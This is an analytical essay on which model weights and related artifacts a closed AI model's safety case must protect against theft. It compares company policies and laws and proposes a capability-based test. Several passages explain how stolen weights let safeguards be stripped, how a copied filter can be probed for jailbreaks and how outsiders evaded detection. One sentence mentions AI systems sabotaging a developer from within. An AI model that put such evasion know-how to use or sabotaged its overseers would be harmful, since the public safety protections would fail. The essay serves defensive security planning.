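# Which model weights and related artifacts a safety case for a closed AI model must protect

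## What a closed-deployment safety argument assumes about the weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), the code that runs it and enough computing power can use the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets them filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and cut off customers, and they rely on these controls when they argue that a model with dangerous abilities is safe to offer. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. Weight security, the protection of weights against theft and leaks, therefore matters for public safety as well as for trade secrets.

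### How weights come about, and what copies training leaves

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections, in which an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly after each mistake to improve the model. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or computer code is stored in the weights, rather than in rules written by a programmer.

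During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not been trained to follow instructions, reason or refuse requests. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with worked examples, human ratings and, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of the answers. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and also makes it more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The developer then combines the model with filters, tools and an interface, and serves it to users. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone who steals the weights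 avoids nearly all of that expense.

Training, post-training and deployment each produce copies or variants of the weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Post-training can also produce a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. For serving, engineers may make quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Customers who pay to adapt a model create fine-tuned variants. Every machine that serves users must hold weights in the memory of its chips. This hardware is often outside the developer's physical control, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

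### Safety cases and closed deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence is enough, and reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe.

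*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective can be a numerical limit on risk, as in the paper's sketch, where a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can access the model and how. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and an automated monitor flags suspicious activity to staff.

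In a closed deployment, the developer offers the model only through an interface it controls and does not hand over the weights. Some companies allow use only inside their own app, others let customers' software send requests to the model, and some let customers fine-tune it. In each case, the computation happens on machines that the developer or its partners run. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

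How much a safety case depends on closed deployment varies with the kind of argument the developer makes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of argument about misuse. An inability case rests on tests showing that the model lacks the skill to help with a severe harm. This case mostly still holds if the weights are stolen, because the copy lacks the skill too, but a thief can train the copy further. A careful case allows for this, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which includes a margin for gains from better prompting and substantial further training. Once a model does have dangerous skills, the developer has to argue from mitigations instead, and that argument depends heavily on where the mitigations operate.

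### What travels with the weights

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a full safety argument based on mitigations for a hypothetical AI assistant. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The developer in their example uses six kinds of protection, which differ greatly in how well they work once a copy of the weights is outside the developer's control.

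| Protection | How it works | In a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself declines harmful requests | Present, until the thief trains it away |
| Identity checks | A banned user has trouble opening a new account | Absent |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate filters block harmful requests and answers | Absent |
| Account bans and reports to the authorities | The developer acts on logged incidents | Absent |
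| Bounty for jailbreaks | The developer pays people who report ways around the safeguards | No effect |
| Patching | The developer retrains the model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks | Ends on the day of the theft |

Only refusal training is in the weights. The others are deployment safeguards, which work only while the developer runs the model. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate language models that read the inputs and outputs of the company's Claude models and block a narrow range of material on weapons. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from parts of this filtering, which it can do because the filter is a separate program from the model.

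Anyone who obtains the weights gets all of the model's capabilities, along with its trained behaviour, which they can edit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes of work can remove safeguards trained into a model. Gaps in the model's knowledge also remain in the weights, and they are harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material before training can protect against malicious fine-tuning about ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Developers of open-weight models must work on such protections, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges them to go beyond access controls and build safeguards into the model. A closed developer can rely on filters and bans, but its safety case then holds only as long as the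 deployment stays closed.

### The argument, step by step

Stripped to its frame, the argument for a capable closed model runs as follows.

1. Without safeguards, the model could give people real help in causing a serious harm.
2. Filters, monitoring and account bans stop enough of that help from getting through.
3. Therefore the service, as offered, is acceptably safe.

The developer establishes the opening premise by testing a version of the model without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that these tests reveal dangerous capabilities, since otherwise an inability case would be enough. The result is also the developer's own evidence that a copy without safeguards would be dangerous.

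For the claim about safeguards, their developer hires a red team, people whose job is to get harmful requests past the protections, and measures how long they take. The authors then convert the delay into risk. The people of concern are novices, with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, who differ in how much time they will put into an attempt. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. Then

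R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

is the risk, and the model's contribution is the difference between R with the assistant on offer and R without it. Safeguards enter through *p*. Write p₁ for the chance of success with an unguarded model and p₂ for the chance with a guarded one. If a novice gets through *Q* requests per unit of time, and *E*(*r*) is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, then

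p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

The guarded model gives the same help as an unguarded one, but more slowly. In a hypothetical case, a novice needs 300 answers and can use ten a day, so with an unguarded model he reaches a certain chance of success in 30 days. If he must also spend a day finding a jailbreak for each answer, he reaches the same chance after 330 days. The risk estimate is low because most people will have given up by then.

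Now suppose he has a stolen copy. He has no filter to evade and no account to lose, so *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero, p₂ becomes nearly equal to p₁, and the risk among people with access to the copy returns nearly to that of the unguarded model. Someone must still find hardware that can run the model, and may have to train out its refusals, but one person has to do this work only once, whereas the safeguards in the example hinder every request. Other novices don't have to steal the weights themselves, because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, whoever obtains the weights could strip the safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

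*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that models that screen inputs and outputs are useful in deployment but cannot stop someone with the weights from changing the model itself. By improving these filters, a developer could double the red team's average time to a jailbreak without making a stolen copy any less dangerous.

Theft also removes the developer's means of recovery. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken as more people probe them, so the developer in their example promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. They simulate a bad case in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards for any question. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, and a month is enough to repair the safeguards or, at worst, restrict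 access. Risk from a stolen copy would start to rise in much the same way, but the developer could not patch the copy or switch it off. Their case touches on this in a supporting claim that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

Safeguards on closed services can fail without any theft of the weights. Users still find jailbreaks, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to research in which fine-tuning through a company's own interface undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. These failures, however, take place on machines the developer controls, where it has a chance to notice them and respond. Anthropic had the same chance when outsiders got into its restricted Mythos model through a contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they avoided suspicious requests so that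 the company would not find them and shut them out.

The conclusion remains true as worded after a theft, because the service is as safe as it was before and harm from a copy in someone else's data centre is outside the scope. But this reading makes the safety case nearly worthless to the people who use it. A board or regulator deciding whether a model should go on sale wants to know how much harm will follow from that decision, including harm from a copy stolen from the serving machines.

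The argument therefore depends on nobody being able to run the model outside the safeguards. Others can still hold copies, as cloud companies do when they host models for developers. Anthropic requires that models in a partner's environment meet the same deployment criteria and that the partner apply equivalent security controls. In a footnote to its standard, the company concedes that red-team tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if the weights are released, because fine-tuning removes the safeguards so easily.

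### More than one file

"The weights are secure" usually brings to mind a single file, the finished model that customers use. Anthropic defines the asset under its security standard as model weights, the numbers that embody the model's capabilities, and leaves other intellectual property to its wider security programme. That is a natural place to start. But the argument above fails if anyone obtains the dangerous capability in a form that runs without the safeguards, and the finished model is only one of the artifacts (files, model copies and pieces of know-how) from which a thief might get it. Which of them, then, must a safety case for a closed model show to be secure? Besides the released weights, five classes are candidates:

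- Checkpoints from training, because a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model and an early one may save a thief much of the cost of pretraining.
- Helpful-only models and others without safety training, because they have no refusals for a thief to remove.
- Customer fine-tunes, together with the small add-on files called adapters and smaller models trained from the original, because they can carry its abilities into places with weaker protection.
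- Quantized and otherwise compressed copies, because they are quicker to smuggle out and need less hardware to run.
- Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and design know-how behind a model, because they could let a well-funded rival build something equivalent without taking any weights at all.

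## Which weights laws and company policies name, and a test based on capability

Most laws and company policies on protecting AI models from theft use the phrase "model weights" without saying which weights they mean, which limits their use as a list of what a safety case must cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares 12 company policies. All but that of the South Korean company Naver contain measures to secure model weights. In the passages that METR quotes, only a few companies mention checkpoints, algorithmic secrets or any of the other artifacts that a safety case might need to protect.

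### What the companies promise to protect

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, ties protection against theft to what a model can do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the product or "via theft of model weights". For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the recommendation broadens from theft to "unauthorized access to or modification of models (including via stolen or modified model weights)".

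These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one on known weapons but says it cannot commit to following all of them on its own. The policy contains nothing about saved checkpoints, helpful-only models or quantized copies. The closest it comes is a recommendation for models that can automate AI research, which is that developers guarding against malicious insiders should account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces".

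Anthropic's reporting rules also depend on deployment. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must cover all its publicly deployed models and any internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An unused checkpoint on a storage server falls into neither group, though a thief could still copy it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, mentions more kinds of model, but mainly to settle which ones need testing. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will "select an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. Its testers use a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, in effect a helpful-only model, which may have to be a separate model. Under a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below its "High" capability threshold ordinarily need no extra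 safety measures unless there is reason to believe that they have become significantly more capable. The footnote has no corresponding rule for models made from one above the threshold.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its top threshold, "Critical", whether or not it plans to release them. Checkpoints from such a training run would therefore need attention from the start. The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its safety framework, after determining that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

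OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a list of assets. It names model weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets, and describes encryption, monitoring and access controls for "unreleased model weights". OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice.

Google DeepMind (2025) recommended stronger security against the theft of weights because a thief can remove most safeguards. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, the company matched each dangerous capability to a recommended level of security. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the main addition in that version as a new kind of capability level, which the company will track in certain domains.

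The company's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its fullest statement about what to secure, says that developers should in principle protect models from all stages of training, along with auxiliary classifiers. Although a classifier that screens requests cannot itself help anyone build a weapon, someone with a private copy can try thousands of phrasings against it unobserved, then use the successful ones on the live service.

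In the passages that METR quotes, several other companies also cover more than the finished model. Amazon encrypts "intermediate checkpoint results" and temporary copies made for experiments, and it aims to keep outsiders away from its guardrails as well as its weights. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, describes a level of security strong enough to stop even state-backed thieves from taking "model weights or key algorithmic secrets", although its description of the next level up mentions only weights. xAI promises to protect "critical model information". It also takes measures against large-scale copying of its models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out as it works towards an answer, because a rival can train on them.

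Magic, a company that builds coding models, plans to guard its weights and "other resource-intensive outputs of our training process". This wording usefully describes why an artifact is valuable, whatever its form. But the resources spent on training are an imperfect guide to an artifact's value. An adapter may take an afternoon to train and still supply the one skill that a stolen model lacks.

### What the laws cover

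California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As METR quotes the law, the framework must describe cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" could mean the weights of models that are not yet on sale, which would leave out the weights that a closed deployment depends on. It could also mean any weights that the developer has not published. The second reading is more sensible, since a company that sells access through an interface has released a service but not the weights. On that reading, the law covers every saved copy of a closed frontier model's weights. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also supports this reading, because it includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and an archived checkpoint is in storage.

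The European Union's Code of Practice uses broader terms. Developers who sign it promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", and must keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release or access acceptable. The lifecycle includes training, so the promise covers checkpoints, though the Code does not name them. The Code is voluntary and gives detailed guidance on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

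According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which is why the laws resemble the company policies. Lawmakers who started from documents about "model weights" had little reason to distinguish between kinds of copy.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to protect the "covered model derivatives" under their control as well as the original model. The term covered unmodified copies of a large model, copies changed after training, copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power, and copies combined with other software. A US export rule of January 2025 instead controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind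 the rule. A limit based on training compute is easy to apply to a finished model, but it can miss models derived from it, because a small model can learn a good deal from a large one with far less computation.

The table below shows whether the quoted wording of each current text covers each of the five classes of artifact. "Named" means the wording mentions the class, "implied" means the class falls under a general term such as "weights" or "models", and "unsaid" means the wording does not cover it. The quotations for SB 53, the EU Code and the last four companies come from METR.

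| Text | What it protects | Checkpoints | Helpful-only models | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "model weights" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unsaid |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "frontier AI model access" | Named, for testing | Described, for testing | Named, for testing | Named, for testing | Unsaid |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "unreleased model weights" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Training data only |
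| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "model weights" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unsaid |
| California SB 53 | "unreleased model weights" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unsaid |
| EU Code, Commitment 6 | "models" over the whole lifecycle | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unsaid |
| Amazon | weights and guardrails | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unsaid |
| G42 | weights and algorithmic secrets | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
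| Magic | weights and other costly outputs | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Code only |
| xAI | "critical model information" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |

Read literally, "model weights" includes checkpoints, helpful-only models and quantized copies. A developer that read the phrase this way would already secure most of what a thief might want. But the wording also allows another developer to secure only the finished model, and an auditor working from either company's policy would find it hard to object.

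Even read generously, the phrase also leaves out the key to an encrypted file of weights, the filters that screen requests, and unpublished training methods. It is doubtful whether an adapter counts as a model's weights, since it does nothing without its original model. Yet the phrase covers every small, harmless model a company has, and a security team that has to guard all of them equally will have less time for the dangerous ones.

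### A test based on capability

A developer could instead decide what to protect by working out what a thief could do with it. None of these laws or policies contains the full test, but they supply its parts: a level of dangerous ability, a class of attacker, and a comparison with what is already available. These parts combine into the following rule.

The protected set contains the artifacts that the safety case must show to be secured. A set of artifacts S belongs in it if a thief with budget B could reach the capability threshold T with S and public resources, but not with public resources alone.

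S can be a single file or several artifacts taken from different places. T is the level of ability at which an inability case fails and the developer has to rely on safeguards, so developers who have written a safety case have already chosen T. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats.

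The budget B covers the money, chips, data, skilled staff and time the thief can add after the theft. It excludes the resources needed for the theft itself, which depend on how well the developer guards the artifact. Public resources include open-weight models, research papers, datasets, rented computers, commercial AI services and anything that has already leaked.

The rule is easier to use when written in terms of completion cost, the least that a thief must add to get from what he holds to a model that reaches T. Write κ(S) for the completion cost with the set S in hand, and κ(∅) for the cost with nothing stolen. Then S passes the test when

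κ(S) ≤ B < κ(∅).

Suppose a group starting from public resources would have to spend $200 million to reach T, while a group with the released weights would need only $50,000 for hardware and some fine-tuning. The weights then pass the test for any budget from $50,000 up to $200 million, because a group with less could not afford to use them by itself and a group with more would not need them. The gap between the two costs roughly indicates how many more people could gain the dangerous ability if the weights were stolen.

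Anthropic used similar reasoning in October 2024 when it stopped requiring protection against distillation attacks under its lower security standard. It said that models stored under that standard had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. The copying method had not changed, but a thief could not gain enough from it to justify the precaution.

The test also explains why Google DeepMind and Amazon want to protect their filters. The public resources include the developer's service, with its safeguards. If a thief could use a copy of the filter to learn to evade it and get dangerous help from the live model, the filter meets the test even though it contains no dangerous ability. Losing the filter is less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can replace the filter and ban the thief's account.

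### Why artifacts have to be tested together

An adapter modifies the behaviour of a specific model and is useless without it. Encrypted weights are useless without their key, and the key is a short string of digits that contains no part of the model. A developer that tested each artifact separately would find that none provides the model's capabilities, and might conclude that none needs much protection. But a thief who collected all of them, even from different places over a year, would have the whole model.

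Testing combinations of artifacts can include items that do not need protection. If the weights pass the test, then the weights plus an unrelated file also pass. The remedy is to look for minimal sufficient sets, which pass the test but fail it if any one member is removed. An artifact belongs in the protected set if it is part of at least one minimal sufficient set.

A hypothetical developer has four artifacts: an encrypted file of the released weights, the key to that file, an adapter that a customer in biology trained, and a merged copy of the weights and adapter, which an engineer made, quantized, and left unencrypted on a test server. Dangerous skill is scored out of 100, and the threshold T is 70. A thief with the chosen budget can reach the following scores. The numbers are invented.

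| What the thief holds | Best score within the budget | Reaches T? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | No |
| The encrypted weights, the key or the adapter alone | 40 | No |
| The adapter with either the encrypted weights or the key | 40 | No |
| The encrypted weights and the key | 65 | No |
| The encrypted weights, the key and the adapter | 78 | Yes |
| The merged copy alone | 74 | Yes |

Four artifacts make 16 combinations, counting the empty one. Nine pass, which are the eight that include the merged copy and the one made up of the encrypted weights, the key and the adapter. Only that last combination and the merged copy by itself are minimal. Each of the four artifacts appears in one of these two combinations, so all four belong in the protected set.

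The four items do not all need the same protection. The merged copy must be secure on its own, and the simplest way to ensure that is to delete it. A thief would need all of the other three, so the developer has to protect only one of them, and the key is probably the easiest to guard. METR quotes Amazon as taking a similar approach, encrypting model data and managing the keys with a certified service. A real inventory would be longer. For example, it would include the decrypted weights in the memory of machines that serve customers, since someone who copied those would not need the key.

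Changing the assumptions changes the list, sometimes in unexpected ways. If the thief has enough money to do his own fine-tuning, he can raise the score of the encrypted weights and key from 65 to 72. These two artifacts then form a minimal sufficient set. The adapter drops off the list because he no longer needs it, so the list gets shorter even though the danger has grown. If the customer posts the adapter online, it becomes a public resource, and the thief again needs to steal only the encrypted weights and key.

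Each additional artifact doubles the number of combinations, so 30 artifacts make more than a billion. In practice, a developer can skip most of them. An extra artifact never makes a thief weaker, so once a set passes the test, the developer doesn't need to test larger sets that contain it. Engineers also know which files depend on one another, so they can test single artifacts first and then only the combinations in which one item unlocks or improves another.

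### Difficulties with the threshold and the budget

A model may be expert at breaking into computers but mediocre at biology, and a quantized copy may lose some skills and keep others. The developer therefore has to run the test separately for each threshold in its safety case and protect whatever passes any of them. T is still a judgement, and the protected set can be no more precise than that judgement. OpenAI begins with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", and its safety advisers may then call for deeper study, such as laboratory work or questioning by experts, before they decide.

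Measuring completion cost takes more work, but the developer is well placed to do it because it can give a team the artifact and the budget and see how far the team gets. OpenAI already says testing should match the access an attacker would have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for cases where it plans to release the weights. A developer that takes theft seriously would fine-tune during testing even if it didn't plan to release the weights, because a thief could fine-tune them too.

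The choice of budget matters more, and no measurement can settle it. For known weapons, Anthropic considers individuals and small teams. For new weapons, it considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. For models that automate research, it includes groups backed by the most capable states. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000. An early checkpoint that needs $1 million of further training would have to be protected if the test assumed a state's budget, but not if it assumed $30,000.

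The thief and the eventual user may also be different people, since whoever finishes a stolen model can pass it on. If the developer sets B at the level of a novice, it misses this route, because no novice could have finished the work. If it sets B at the level of a rich state, it may find that the state could reach T without stealing anything, and conclude that there is nothing to protect. It is safer to use two budgets:

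κ(S) ≤ B(thief) and B(user) < κ(∅).

The test requires that the thief be able to complete the model and that the people who receive it be unable to reach T without the theft. In the earlier example, the released weights would pass this test for a thief with $300 million if the thief might share the completed model with people who have a few thousand dollars.

When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it argued that the biological threat in question depends on large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. The comparison may well be right, but a stolen copy posted online would also reach large numbers of people. The likelihood of theft should affect how much a developer spends on guarding an artifact, but a low likelihood does not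 show that the artifact would be harmless if stolen.

In the same note, Anthropic pointed out that some threats hardly involve theft. Its threshold for automated AI research was mostly about AI systems that might sabotage the company from within. The capability test does not address such sabotage, which requires no theft, so a safety case needs a separate argument to cover it.

A rule that names things is easier for outsiders to check than the test. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a file of weights has been encrypted. To check a completion cost, the auditor has to trust experiments run by the developer, which would save money if the protected set were small. It is sensible to use both. The list would include every full copy of a dangerous model's weights by default, and the developer would have to produce test results to remove one. The test would then be most useful for things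 that "model weights" does not clearly cover, such as keys, adapters, filters and know-how.

### How open models move the baseline

Each new open-weight model may lower the cost of reaching T without theft. Company policies treat this change in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve a comparison with what is publicly available.

When companies define a dangerous ability, they compare the model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind, as METR quotes it, uses a baseline without generative AI. If developers instead compared each model with the previous year's, every step might look small, and a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model that never crossed a threshold.

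When companies decide how to respond to a dangerous ability, they consider the risk from other AI systems. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose, but it must still acknowledge any risk that is significant in absolute terms. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

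The capability test uses both kinds of comparison. The safety case fixes T, while κ(∅) falls as public resources improve. Once κ(∅) falls below the budget of the people the developer is worried about, no set of artifacts passes the test at T, so the protected set for that threshold is empty. The stolen weights would be as dangerous as before, but these people could download something else that serves their purpose.

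Before that happens, however, the protected set may grow. In the earlier example, a thief with public resources scores 40 and needs 70. A fifth artifact might be an unpublished training method that raises any model's score by eight points. With the method alone he reaches 48, so it stays outside the set. If open models improve until public resources take him to 66, the same method takes him to 74, and it joins the set. As open models approach a threshold, a thief needs less help to cross it, so minor secrets that were safe to ignore can become sufficient. When open models reach 70, all the artifacts leave the set.

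The EU Code has a simpler version of this idea. Its cybersecurity commitment exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This spares developers from guarding something that has little to offer a thief, and an outsider can check it more easily than a completion cost. But the exemption and the test can give different answers:

- A closed model may be better than every open one and still fall short of T. The Code requires its developer to secure it, whereas the capability test does not, at least for the harms in the safety case.
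- No open model may match the closed one, yet a group with budget B could fine-tune an open model until it reaches T. The test releases the closed model's artifacts, while the Code goes on protecting them.
- A closed model may be weaker than an open one in general but stronger at the one dangerous skill that matters. A comparison of overall ability would exempt it, and the test would keep it in the set.

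The last case is the most worrying, and it is plausible because companies that release open models can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The resulting model would be excellent at most things but poor at biology. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption should therefore fine-tune both models and compare them on the ability that defines T.

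The gap between closed and open models is usually measured in months. Suppose that a closed model reaches T in January and that open models are nine months behind on the relevant skill. The closed model's artifacts would then leave the protected set for that threshold around October, or earlier if budget B could close the remaining gap. By then the developer will probably have a stronger model whose artifacts pass the test for a higher threshold, so the contents of the protected set will change but the set may not shrink.

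A forecast of the lag is a poor reason to relax security in advance, because the open model may be released late or not at all. The developer should wait until it has tested a downloadable model and found that it reaches T. It can then be fairly confident that the capability will remain available, because no one can recall published weights. A commercial service that offers the same capability is weaker evidence, since its owner can add filters or withdraw it.

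Thieves can keep what they take, and an artifact that fails the test today may pass next year, when chips are cheaper and someone has published a better training method. OpenAI regards any single measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because methods for drawing out those abilities keep improving. The developer should therefore test each artifact against the resources a thief is likely to have while the copy could still be useful. This matters most for artifacts that are unfinished when stolen.

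## Checkpoints saved during training

Large training runs crash often, so the training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first open language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists more than 500 of these checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps. Companies with closed models rarely disclose which checkpoints they keep, so most of the evidence on partly trained models comes from developers that publish theirs. Ai2 has done this for three generations of Olmo models, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announced a similar release in September, covering every major stage of training. These models are much smaller and weaker than the leading closed ones, so they can show how capability builds up over a run but not the point at which a frontier model becomes dangerous.

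### Why developers keep checkpoints, and what the files contain

Developers also save checkpoints so that they can compare versions and branch off new ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a base model with 32 billion weights at four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) before settling on a version. The team also used a smaller base model to make a reasoning model, a chat model and several models trained by reinforcement learning alone. They averaged the weights of separate checkpoints too, which sometimes gave a better model than any of the originals. The rejected candidates and the checkpoints used in each average can be nearly as good as the chosen version, and they stay on disk until someone deletes them.

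The weights in the chips' memory, which change at every training step, fit *CloakLM*'s description of weights in training as short-lived and confined to a few tightly managed clusters, unlike the copies that serve customers. Saved checkpoints last much longer, and how exposed they are depends on who can access the research cluster.

A checkpoint made for restarting contains more than the weights. It also records the step number, the position in the training data and the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into a change in the weights. The common method, Adam, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. Let *g* be the gradient for a weight *w*, meaning how steeply the error changes as *w* changes. At each step, leaving out a small correction that matters only at the start, Adam computes

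m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient and *v* is a running average of its square, so weights with large, erratic gradients get smaller updates. The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a model with 32 billion weights, the weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the two averages add 256 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each.

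A thief doesn't need the optimizer's running averages. With β₂ at its common value of 0.999, *v* mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, so someone who restarts with empty averages and a low learning rate can rebuild them within a few thousand steps. By comparison, pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million steps. Fine-tuning usually starts with a fresh optimizer anyway. Under the capability test, optimizer state therefore belongs to no minimal sufficient set, because any set that passes with it also passes without it. However, some training software stores a high-precision copy of the weights in the same file as the averages. That file needs as much protection as the model itself, even if its name suggests that it contains only optimizer state.

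### What a thief holds at each stage, and the cost of finishing it

Ettinger and colleagues give an unusually full account of training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining took 47 of those days, including midtraining, a short phase on selected data such as mathematics and code, and a further phase on long documents. Post-training took the remaining nine days and had three steps: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

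The table prices the remaining work at the rent of the whole cluster, about $49,000 a day.

| Stolen after | What the thief holds | Cluster time still needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 9.5 days, about 12% of pretraining compute | A model that continues text, with patchy knowledge | 46.5 days | $2.3 million |
| Pretraining | Broad knowledge, weaker mathematics and code | 11.5 days | $0.57 million |
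| Midtraining and long documents | The finished base model | 9 days | $0.44 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A model that follows instructions and reasons | 7 days | $0.34 million |
| Reinforcement learning | The complete model | None | Hardware to run it |

A thief with the finished base model thus avoids more than four-fifths of the cost. The thief might save even more, because Ai2 spent much of the nine days trying out settings and evaluating the results. Each of the four fine-tuning runs used 256 chips for 36 hours, or about $18,000 of computing, and a thief who already knew the right learning rate would need only one run. More ambitious post-training costs more, as when Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which comes to about $226,000 at the same price.

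These figures exclude staff, data and research. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and the 56 days cover only applying it to the larger model. The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek V3 likewise covers only chip-hours, priced at market rates. Ai2's *omai compute now live* estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort is exploratory work. At that ratio, the full effort costs more than five times as much as the final run. Someone who steals a checkpoint benefits from all the exploration that went into it, but must do their own exploration for the remaining stages or steal the recipe too.

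### How scores rise with training

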